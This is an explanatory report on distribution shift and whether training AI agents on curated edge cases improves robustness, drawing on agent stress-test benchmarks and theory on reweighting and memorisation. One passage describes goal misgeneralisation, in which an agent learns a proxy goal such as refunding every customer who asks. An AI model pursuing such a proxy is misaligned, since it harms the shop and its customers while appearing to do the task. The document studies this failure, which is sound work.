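# Distribution shift and brittle agents: does training on curated edge cases improve robustness?

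## Distribution shift, edge cases and what it means to curate them

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a machine-learning system was trained on and those it encounters in use. A model trained to read scans from one group of hospitals may make errors on scans from another group's equipment, and a driving model may fail in weather missing from its training recordings. One proposed remedy is to deliberately add rare, difficult or faulty situations to the training data. Whether that makes AI agents more robust depends a good deal on what counts as an edge case, and people use the term for several different things.

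Suppose an online shop trains a customer-service agent. In training, each customer gives an order number and makes one request, and each lookup in the order database returns a complete, correct record. After deployment, a customer writes that an item arrived broken again, gives no order number, and switches halfway through the message from asking for a replacement to asking for a refund. The database times out, then returns half a record on the next try. The agent picks the wrong order and refunds it.

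*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) treats this mismatch as general: developers train agents on carefully written instructions and stable tools, then release them to users who express themselves unclearly and software that fails. Current systems do perform worse under such conditions. When *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) disturbed the information that ten recent models worked from, the models lost on average 21.8% of their score on one benchmark and 26.4% on another.

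An agent here is a system that works on a task over several steps. At each step it either writes to the user or calls a tool (an outside program, such as a database search), then reads the response. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first message to the last action. The training distribution is the range of situations the agent encounters during training and how often each occurs. The deployment distribution is the equivalent for the situations it encounters after it is deployed.

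Developers train agents in two main ways. In imitation learning, usually called supervised fine-tuning when applied to language models, the system copies recorded demonstrations, such as transcripts of good clerks at work. If the clerks made no mistakes, the transcripts contain none to learn from, so developers sometimes add recovery data, which are examples that start from a mistake or fault and show how to correct it. In reinforcement learning, the system makes its own attempts and is rewarded according to the outcomes. Chen and colleagues, for example, run each task 64 times, have another model score every attempt, and reinforce the behaviour in attempts that score above their group's average. Neither method alone protects against distribution shift. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the user queries, available actions, returned observations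 and subject domain in a controlled test environment. Agents from both kinds of training performed worse, though not equally.

### Four things called an edge case

The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) found no agreed definition of an edge case, even though engineers in that field build safety tests around them. It uses the working definition "a novel or rare situation that still needs specific design attention". Novel situations include new arrivals on the road, such as the first e-scooters, whether or not they are uncommon. Some engineers use "corner case" for an unusual combination of ordinary conditions and "edge case" for an extreme value of a single condition, but the literature mostly uses the terms interchangeably. In this report, an edge case is a situation that is rare or marginal in the training data but needs particular handling. This definition still covers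 four different things, and data that helps with one may not help with another.

Some edge cases are simply rare. The shop's training data may contain two customers in a hundred thousand who paid with a gift card from another country. This rarity depends on the training set, which is why Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to fixed catalogues of odd driving scenes and instead judge each scene against the distribution of the data. Rare situations make up the long tail, and together they are common. For example, a thousand kinds of request that each account for one message in ten thousand add up to a tenth of the traffic.

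Difficulty, meaning how often a particular model fails, is different from rarity. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a traffic scene can be statistically rare but trivial to predict, or common but very dangerous, and that a scene one model finds hard may be easy for another. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured rarity and difficulty separately on 287,820 short episodes from street-walking videos. It classed the 5% of episodes with the most unusual combinations of objects and movement as rare, and the roughly 4.9% where its navigation model planned the worst paths as hard. It reports that 24.18% of the hard episodes were also rare and 14.48% of the rare episodes were also hard. These shares should be nearly equal because the two sets are nearly the same size, so the published figures are not quite consistent. Both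 are above the roughly 5% expected by chance, but most of the hard episodes are not rare.

The reason an example is hard also matters for training, because more data helps with only some kinds of difficulty. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), from the driverless-car company Waymo, separates objects that a detector misses because it has seen too few similar examples from objects that it misses because the view is ambiguous. More data can teach the detector about oddly shaped trucks, but it cannot restore the missing laser readings from a car hidden behind another car.

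A distinguishing case is a situation in which the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different actions. A proxy goal is a substitute that earns nearly full reward in training but diverges from the intended goal elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze whose cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner does about as well there as one that has learned to go to the cheese, but it does worse when the cheese is elsewhere. In the shop, suppose that every training customer who asks for a refund is entitled to one. Then "refund whoever asks" and "refund whoever the rules entitle" earn the same reward, and only a case in which a customer asks without being entitled distinguishes them.

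Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a situation non-distinguishing when every policy (way of choosing actions) that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Training on such a situation gives no signal against pursuing the proxy as well as possible, so adding more customers who are entitled to refunds would not help. A customer whose case does distinguish the two goals need not look unusual or confuse the agent, which may issue the wrong refund fluently.

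Other edge cases come from faults in the agent's surroundings, where the user's aim is ordinary but something between the agent and the task is broken or misleading. Xu and colleagues give the example of an outdated policy document that leads a customer-service agent to approve a refund the current rules forbid. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the problems found in large logs of user-agent exchanges into ten kinds. Five come from users: ambiguous instructions, contradictory instructions, irrelevant detail, drifting topics, and questions that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge. The other five come from tools: outright failures and truncated, wrong, misleading or padded results. These problems are not necessarily rare in deployment, but they are rare in training because the people who build training environments tend to leave them out.

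To study such faults, researchers use perturbations, which are controlled changes to an agent's inputs or environment that leave the task solvable. The task must stay solvable because any agent would fail an impossible one. Xu and colleagues, for example, delete a fact that the agent needs, but a simulated user will supply it if the agent asks. The robustness gap is the drop in success rate between the unperturbed and perturbed versions of the same tasks. If the shop's agent completes 80% of unperturbed tasks and 60% of perturbed ones, the gap is 20 percentage points, or a quarter of its original success rate. Papers report the gap both ways, so the size of a "20% loss" may differ considerably between papers.

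### Known rarities and complete novelties

Shifts differ in kind too. Known rare cases can become common: after a faulty batch goes on sale, complaints about broken goods rise from one message in a hundred to one in five, and the agent has at least some experience of them. Or deployment can bring situations that were absent from training altogether, as when the shop replaces its order system and the agent faces commands it has never used. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe both through the probability that some attribute of the data takes a value *v*:

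- low-data drift: p_train(*v*) is much smaller than p_test(*v*)
- unseen data shift: p_train(*v*) = 0 while p_test(*v*) > 0

Wiles and colleagues treat unseen data shift as a special case of low-data drift. Formally it is one, but a standard correction for rare values doesn't work when a value never appears in training. That correction weights each training example by p(*v*)/p_train(*v*), the value's true frequency divided by its frequency in training, so examples from a group with a hundredth of its true share each get a weight of 100. When p_train(*v*) is zero, there are no examples to weight. Wiles and colleagues also describe spurious correlation, in which two attributes, such as asking for a refund and being entitled to one, occur together in training but not reliably in use.

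Agents can face much more than unfamiliar requests. When an agent enters a new environment, the changes include background knowledge, the form of the observations and the available actions (*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, 2026). Test tasks are out-of-domain when their tools, states or goals differ in kind from those in training.

Success against one kind of shift is weak evidence of success against another. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 image models with 19 methods, and the best method varied with the dataset and the shift. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), classifiers trained on some artificial image corruptions were mostly robust only to those corruptions, and robustness to corruptions did not carry over to natural changes in the data. However, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution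 Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test data and found that a method that helped with one shift tended to help with others, even if it was designed for only one.

The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Jeon and colleagues compared methods for making classifiers generalise, and broad image alterations, such as random changes of colour and geometry, worked best. The classifiers that failed to transfer were trained on a few specific corruptions. Curated edge cases are usually closer to those corruptions than to broad alterations, because someone has picked them with certain failures in mind. Training on them may still transfer, but we can't assume that without measuring it.

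### What an average conceals

Let *z* stand for a type of situation, p(*z*) for how often it occurs, and r(*z*) for how often the system fails when it does. Xia and colleagues write the average risk R as a sum over all types:

R = Σ p(*z*) · r(*z*)

Say the shop's agent fails on 2% of common requests and 60% of rare ones. While rare requests make up 1% of the traffic,

R = 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.0258,

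an overall failure rate of 2.58%, which many managers would accept. If rare requests grow to 20% of the traffic,

R = 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.136,

or 13.6%. The agent is exactly as good as before. Only the mix has changed, and the rare requests, which used to cause fewer than a quarter of the failures, now cause almost nine in ten.

The same calculation shows why ordinary test scores are a poor guide to whether curation has worked. Suppose added training halves the failure rate on rare requests, from 60% to 30%, and changes nothing else. The overall failure rate falls from 13.6% to 7.6% on the new traffic, but only from 2.58% to 2.28% on the old traffic, a change that could easily go undetected in a small test.

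The calculation assumes that the failure rate r(*z*) stays fixed while the frequency p(*z*) changes. This is reasonable when the new cases resemble those in the training data, but less so when the new complaints about broken goods differ from the few seen in training. A type of situation absent from training adds zero to the training average whatever its failure rate, so an agent can have a good average and still fail on that type every time.

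### Ways to curate, and what a fair test needs

Curated edge-case data consists of training examples or environments that developers have deliberately chosen, collected or generated to cover edge cases. They have five main ways of getting it:

- They can reweight, showing the rare examples they already have more often, which can cost accuracy on ordinary ones.
- They can collect, as Jiang and colleagues do when they search unlabelled driving recordings for objects unlike the familiar ones and send those to human labellers.
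- They can generate, using a model to produce new examples or to alter one attribute of an old example while keeping the rest.
- They can inject faults, as Chen and colleagues do when they garble a share of the tool results during training.
- They can search adversarially, letting a second program look for the situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result.

A fair test of any of these compares it with adding the same amount of ordinary data. More data often helps whatever it contains, so a before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate the effect of curation from the effect of quantity. Jiang and colleagues gave every selection method the same budget of 1,268 labelled object tracks, about 3% of the remaining pool. The detector's average precision, a score between 0 and 1, started at 0.845, and random selection raised it to 0.873. Picking the tracks on which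 the detector had done worst raised it to only 0.865, even though that method used the true labels to choose. Without the random baseline, that gain would have looked like a modest success. The two methods that selected for rarity reached 0.882 and 0.886.

The test set must also be made by a different method from the training data. If developers know that an image classifier will be tested on motion blur, they can trivially adapt to the test by blurring the training images. Excluding the exact test corruptions from training is not always enough. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) reports large gains from training alterations that only looked similar to the test corruptions, and warns that these gains may generalise poorly to dissimilar corruptions.

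Studies of agents often meet only one of these conditions. Xia and colleagues, for example, compared hard examples with random ones. On hard test episodes, extra random data cut the average path error from 0.286 to 0.277 metres, while extra hard data cut it to 0.230. But they used the same rule, based on the same model's errors, to pick both the hard training data and the hard test episodes, so the result mainly shows that a model can learn to correct its own known weaknesses. Across all test episodes, training on the hard data alone increased the error.

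Chen and colleagues tested their agents on the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, and the two papers share eight authors. The faults Chen and colleagues used in training (ambiguous, inconsistent and redundant users; failed, incomplete, misleading and redundant tool results) all have counterparts among the benchmark's ten kinds of fault. The test is still demanding, because the tasks are different and Wang and colleagues tuned the faults to do as much damage as possible while leaving each task solvable. But it measures resistance to familiar kinds of fault, so a shop whose tools fail in some other way would need a separate test.

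## How much current agents lose when conditions change

Stress tests measure how much a finished agent's score drops when its conditions are disturbed. The task stays the same, so any drop is due to the disturbance or to chance.

### Twelve ways to disturb a task

In October 2026 Xu and colleagues published one of the more systematic tests of this kind. They alter one of an agent's four inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier conversation, or the tool descriptions. For each input, they remove something the agent needs, add something irrelevant, or insert something wrong, which makes twelve kinds of perturbation. A language model writes each edit, and a second one checks that only one input has changed, that the goal is the same, and that the agent can still reach the answer.

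The tasks came from two benchmarks, 25 from each. APEX-Agents contains assignments from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers work across ordinary software applications, and each attempt either succeeds or fails. Ten models tried every task once without perturbation and once under each perturbation, so each model made 300 perturbed attempts per benchmark. The mean score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%.

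The table lists the models by their score on a general capability index. "Loss" is the share of a model's undisturbed score that it lost.

| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents, undisturbed | Loss | Toolathlon, undisturbed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 28.1% |
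| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 22.1% |

A model's undisturbed score poorly predicts how much it will lose when conditions change. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on undisturbed APEX-Agents, but Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had both the highest undisturbed score and the largest loss. On Toolathlon, three models with undisturbed scores of 32.0 lost 11.6%, 24.7% and 28.1%.

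General capability helps a little. The three models at the top of the index lost less than half as much as the others on average, but with only ten models, the correlation isn't statistically significant on either benchmark. There are also large exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one index point apart, yet one lost 4.4% on APEX-Agents and the other lost 46.6%. On Toolathlon, the same two models lost nearly the same share. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between losses on the two benchmarks is only about 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A developer who measured robustness on one kind of work would have learned almost nothing about which models were robust on the other.

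Some of that disorder is due to chance. Each model tried each undisturbed task only once, and a Toolathlon score of 16.0 means four successes in 25. One fewer success on those tasks would have changed GLM-5.2's loss from 55.6% to about 41%, and one more would have changed it to about 64%. The gap between the two DeepSeek models on APEX-Agents is much too large to be due to chance.

The changes that lowered scores most also differed between the two benchmarks, at least among the five models with detailed scores on both. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request lowered scores far more than any other change. On APEX-Agents, the losses were more even across changes, with altered procedures and irrelevant additions causing some of the largest.

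In one failure that Xu and colleagues trace in detail, the agent had to work out how much value an acquisition would add for the buyer, in millions of dollars. The method is to subtract the multiple of earnings the buyer pays from the multiple at which the buyer trades, then multiply by the target's earnings: (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6. The perturbation deleted the 17.1 from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure, dismissed a hint in the request about the buyer's multiple, and reported 4.5 × 466 = 2,097, which is the price of the acquisition. The grader would also have accepted it if the agent had asked the user for the missing multiple.

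This lack of suspicion was common in the audited failures, which were all 30 attempts in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the undisturbed task and then failed the disturbed one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that any value or conclusion might be wrong. In two, it expressed a passing doubt. In the last, it identified a problem, concluded that it couldn't finish, and stopped without asking anyone. None of the 30 attempts contains any suspicion that an input had been altered. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the answer. The audit covers only one model's failures, so it doesn't show how often agents notice a problem and recover.

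### Silent faults and visible ones

If agents rarely question their inputs, faults that produce no error message should hurt performance most. Xu and colleagues' results for Hunyuan-3-High weakly support this. Giving a tool a false description lowered the agent's performance by 21.1 percentage points, whereas removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about five. However, each group of edits contains only around 20, and the groups cover different mixes of tasks.

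*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle faulty tools, using 400 tasks. In each, a chosen tool either returns an explicit error, such as "not found", or a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either fault can last for one call or persist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked normally, 49% when a tool returned an explicit error once, and 27% when the error persisted. When the tool returned wrong results without an error, it completed about 6%, whether or not the fault persisted. The other models followed much the same pattern.

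They then added a warning about tool failures to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on tasks with silent one-off faults rose from about 6% to 28%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from about 7% to 43%, while their scores on undisturbed tasks hardly changed. So part of the weakness is that the models trust tools by default, which a warning can reduce, but most of the loss remained. Zhu and colleagues also estimate that, as models get larger, recovery from faults improves 3.66 times more slowly than success on ordinary tasks.

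Visible faults look much less serious in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on a set of general assistant tasks and on 26 airline customer-service tasks. The researchers injected timeouts, login errors and similar failures with a probability of 20%, and most models still scored close to their undisturbed level. Most also coped well with renamed fields and changed date formats. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered scores more, by amounts that varied widely between models. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller test. Across 1,280 attempts by two models, reworded and cluttered requests lowered performance by 8.8%, while the worst of the injected faults, a limit on how often the agent could call a tool, lowered it by 2.5%.

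Visible faults did more harm in Wang and colleagues' AgentNoiseBench, the benchmark on which Chen and colleagues scored their noise-trained agents. Outright tool failures did more damage than any other tool problem. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues tuned the noise to do damage, using OpenAI's o3 as the reference agent, and then kept the same settings for the other agents. Yet o3 lost a smaller share of its score than any other agent on τ²-bench, the customer-service part of the test.

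The average loss across 24 models was 20.8%, though newer versions have since replaced nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to bad tools than to confusing users. They reason that a model can often repair a muddled request from its general knowledge of language, but has no other source for what a tool should have returned. However, most of the difference comes from one benchmark, τ²-bench, where the average success rate falls from 0.64 to 0.42 with tool noise and to 0.56 with user noise. On VitaBench, which also combines users and tools, it falls from 0.41 to 0.32 with tool noise and to 0.33 with user noise.

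How much an agent loses also depends on how severe the disturbance is. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) applied light, medium and heavy versions of the same disturbances to tasks that need only a single tool call. The average success rate of seven models fell from 97.9% without disturbance to 86.9% under light, 72.4% under medium and 49.1% under heavy disturbance. The models still succeeded 91.8% of the time when tool names and descriptions changed, but only 45.5% of the time when the tool's output was incomplete, garbled or contradictory.

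An agent that fails one of these heavily disturbed tasks isn't necessarily brittle, because some of them may have no findable answer. The models did worst when evidence was missing from the outputs, succeeding 14.2% of the time. A human annotator who saw only the altered output could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 of the lightly disturbed cases, but in only 7 of the 20 heavily disturbed ones.

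Real faults can also occur together. Zheng and colleagues tested selected pairs of disturbances at medium strength and found an average success rate of 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the more damaging disturbance in each pair alone. Tests that inject one fault at a time, like those of Xu and colleagues, may therefore understate how much an agent's performance can drop in deployment.

### A world that keeps changing

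Most of these tests change only one thing. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests five models in a small grid game where several things change at once. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door. It sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it, and up to a fifth of those may be misread. Some tiles follow unexplained rules. Hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, the agent jumps to another square every 50 steps, and its movements become less reliable after 100 steps.

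The best success rates were 50%, 42% and 38% on grids of 6 × 6, 8 × 8 and 10 × 10 squares. Gemini 3 Pro led on the smallest and largest grids but came third on the middle one, with 28%. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka take such reversals as a sign that different models suit different kinds of uncertainty. They may be right, but each success rate comes from 50 games, so chance alone typically moves it by about seven points. The main results also include no undisturbed games, so they show that agents struggle in a changing world but not how much the changes lower their success rates.

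Further runs varied one disturbance at a time, and more disturbance sometimes seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when it jumped every ten steps, perhaps because the jumps helped it explore the map. Each setting had only five games, so one win changes the win rate by 20 percentage points, and the curves are at best suggestive. The test of drift in the agent's own abilities is also weaker than it looks, because most wins probably came before the drift began at step 100. Apart from Qwen3, which won almost nothing, the models averaged between 23 and 85 steps in the games they won.

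### Repeats and near-copies

Agents can be brittle even when almost nothing changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Each family of four questions consists of an original and three variants with different names, word order or picture layout. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a family counted as correct only if the model got all 16 answers right, four for each question.

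A fall of this kind comes partly from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would manage that only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Each of the 12 best models solved three of the four questions on every try in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed at all. Different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though reviewers had checked that its logic matched the rest. A developer collecting such cases for training would have trouble spotting them by eye.

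Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the 86% does not estimate reliability on everyday questions. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores, but nobody measured how people would do over 16 attempts. The models gave single replies without tools, so the test measures skills that agents rely on rather than how agents perform in use.

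Agents are also inconsistent when conditions stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the models' sampling randomness turned off where possible, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it every time. An agent that succeeds on one undisturbed attempt and fails on one disturbed attempt might therefore have failed the second time even without the disturbance. This could explain some of the 30 failures in the DeepSeek-V4-Flash audit. Averages over hundreds of attempts are much less affected.

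### Why stress tests can't settle the training question

These tests locate agents' weak points fairly well and show that finished agents often lose a fifth or more of their score under disturbance. They can't show whether training on edge cases would have prevented the loss, because none of them compares it with training on an equal amount of ordinary data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, may differ in size, training data, reinforcement learning rewards and much else, and any of these could explain the gap between them on APEX-Agents. The warning in Zhu and colleagues' prompt also changed robustness considerably without any training, which makes the effect of training harder to isolate.

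Wang and colleagues report that models that reason step by step before acting are mostly less robust than those that don't. They suggest this is because developers train the reasoning models on data with the noise filtered out, so the models treat noise as meaningful when they encounter it. But they did not test this by varying the training data, and the success rates they report cast doubt on the pattern itself. On τ²-bench, most of the models they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning lost a smaller share of their score with it on.

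The perturbations are also invented, even those that Wang and colleagues modelled on real logs. A stress test therefore estimates the failure rate r(*z*) in a given situation, but not how often that situation occurs, p(*z*). For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate falls from 77% to about 6% when a tool is silently wrong. Such errors would lower overall success by about seven percentage points if they occurred in one task in ten, but by less than a tenth of a point if they occurred in one in a thousand.

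## What theory says rare examples can and cannot do

A fault that occurs in one task in a thousand will turn up many times in a large training run, but a developer who waits for examples of much rarer situations may never get one. If a situation occurs in one in 100,000 episodes (complete tasks), the chance of missing it in *n* independent episodes is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% only at about 300,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing at least ten examples requires about 1.6 million episodes.

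Now suppose there are a thousand such situations, which together make up 1% of the traffic. After 100,000 episodes, about 368 of them will not have appeared, and about another 368 will have appeared exactly once. A developer can use the number seen once to estimate how much the dataset is missing, without knowing which situations are missing. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the share of future traffic that belongs to unseen situations is roughly the number of situations seen once divided by the number of episodes. Here that is 368 / 100,000, or 0.37%.

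Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a related limit for language models. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a base model (one that has had only its initial training on text) to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. The argument applies to arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from patterns in other data. A customer's delivery date is such a fact, so a shop's agent has to look it up. Most edge cases are less arbitrary, and curation relies on the patterns they share. For example, a timeout in one database looks much like a timeout in another, so an agent might learn to handle both from examples of one.

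### Reweighting the examples at hand

If rare examples exist but are too few, the cheapest remedy is to count them more heavily. The failure rate in deployment, as before, is R = Σ p(*z*) · r(*z*). Multiplying and dividing each term by p_train(*z*), the situation's frequency in training, gives

R = Σ p_train(*z*) · w(*z*) · r(*z*), where w(*z*) = p(*z*) / p_train(*z*).

So if each training example is counted w(*z*) times, the average failure rate over the training examples equals the failure rate in deployment. This standard correction for rare values is called importance weighting. A developer who trains on the weighted average is in principle training for deployment.

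The division fails when p_train(*z*) is zero. If the shop's new order system is absent from the training data but handles 10% of the traffic, and the agent fails on 60% of those tasks, those failures add six percentage points to the real failure rate and nothing to the weighted average.

Very small frequencies cause a milder version of the problem. If 20 of 10,000 training examples are rare requests, and rare requests make up 20% of deployment, each of the 20 gets a weight of 100. A failure rate of 60% estimated from 20 examples is typically off by about 11 points, and a fifth of that error carries over into the estimated overall failure rate. The weights make the 20 examples count for more, but they add no information about other ways a customer can be unusual.

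Large neural networks add a further difficulty because they can fit every training example. A small model can't, so importance weights affect which examples it gets wrong. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) suspected that the weights would stop mattering once a network could fit every example. They drew on earlier proofs about linear classifiers whose training examples can be separated by a straight boundary. With the usual training method, the boundary gradually settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so its final position depends on where the examples lie and not on how heavily each one is weighted.

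To test this on ordinary networks, they trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images that a network classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that had the same class weights but started from different random values.

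A penalty on large network parameters restored part of the effect, and so did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton point out that this is awkward for a developer, who would have to tune an unrelated setting to get the intended weighting.

Removing examples did have a lasting effect. Deleting part of one class led the network to assign more images to the other, and reweighting the remaining examples did not correct the imbalance. For curation, this suggests that fifty different complaints about broken goods may teach a network something that one complaint with a weight of fifty doesn't.

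The effect of weights fades slowly, however. The most heavily weighted versions of BERT, an early language model, took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tuned it for three or four. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a mathematical account of the fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. As *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) summarises their analysis, weights still matter when training stops after a finite number of steps, because they affect the margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples) and the balance between training and deployment data. An agent fine-tuned for a few passes is therefore probably still sensitive to weights, although these experiments covered only classifiers.

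### When better handling of rare cases pays

Even when reweighting works, it can make an agent worse at ordinary requests. The shop's agent fails on 2% of common requests and 60% of rare ones. Suppose upweighting cuts failures on rare requests to 20% but raises failures on common ones to 3%. If rare requests are a fraction *p* of deployment, the overall failure rates in per cent are

- before: 2(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 2 + 58*p*
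- after: 3(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 3 + 17*p*

The change lowers the overall failure rate only when 41*p* > 1, meaning that rare requests make up more than about 2.4% of requests in deployment. The rate rises from 2.58% to 3.17% if they make up 1%, and falls from 13.6% to 6.4% if they make up 20%.

More generally, if the change adds *a* points of failure on common requests and removes *b* points on rare ones, it reduces total failures when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). If a failure on a rare request costs the shop *k* times as much as one on a common request, the change is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *kb*). With *k* = 10, the threshold for the same training is 1/401, or about 0.25%, so the training is worthwhile even when rare requests are 1% of the traffic.

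The developer also has to know *p*. In a log of 1,000 conversations, a true share of 2.4% produces about 24 rare requests, give or take five, so the measured share could easily be 2% or 3%. If *p* is near the threshold, the developer can't tell from a log of that size whether to reweight.

A trade-off of this kind can arise without any reweighting. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks. When the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was about as high as stable training allows, they split the run into two copies and halved the rate in one. The copy with the higher rate learned highly atypical and mislabelled images faster, while the other learned typical images and those near the boundary between the classes faster. Atypical and borderline images are both commonly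 called "edge cases", yet the higher rate sped up learning on the first group and slowed it on the second. The effect weakened as the number of classes grew, so it may be small in models that do more varied work.

### Why a learner may need to memorise oddities

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that on long-tailed data, a learner has to memorise many odd examples to come close to the best possible accuracy, and that some of those it memorises will be useless. This differs from the usual advice in statistics, which is to avoid fitting every odd example because some are errors in the data.

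A model has memorised an example's label, in this sense, if it gets the example right when trained with it but probably wouldn't when trained without it. The amount of memorisation is the difference between the two probabilities:

mem = Pr[correct, trained with the example] − Pr[correct, trained without it]

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, as pictures of birds divide by species, viewpoint and background. In a long-tailed dataset of *n* examples, many subpopulations will have just one example. Some of these make up around 1/*n* of all cases, so memorising the one example improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation and lowers the overall error by around 1/*n*. Others are far rarer and got into the dataset by luck, and memorising them gains almost nothing. How common each subpopulation is isn't known in advance, and a single example isn't enough to estimate it,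 so a learner that ignores all examples that appear only once also loses the useful ones.

The theorem puts a price on this. In the simplest version,

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong).

The price τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once. If α is the frequency, the chance of one appearance in *n* draws is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so

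τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Feldman calculates this for *n* = 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, meaning that the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and each of these that a learner fails to fit adds at least about 0.47/*n* to its error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses the labels of these examples gets nine in ten wrong. This adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about seven percentage points, to a best achievable error of about 15%.

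Failing to memorise rare examples noticeably reduces accuracy only if some subpopulations have frequencies near 1/*n*. If every subpopulation is either much more common or much rarer than that, the loss is negligible, even if many appear only once in the dataset. Memorising rare examples therefore helps only when similar examples are likely to come up again.

This suggests an advantage of curated data that Feldman doesn't discuss. The learner in the theorem memorises useless examples because it can't identify the useful ones, and Feldman notes that a learner that knew the true frequencies could skip the very rare points. A developer who uses knowledge of the business to pick edge cases supplies some of that missing information. If the developer guesses wrong about what customers will do, the benefit disappears.

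The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The training and test data come from the same distribution, so it concerns rare cases and not a shift in their frequency.
- Subpopulations do not overlap, and every member of one has the same correct label.
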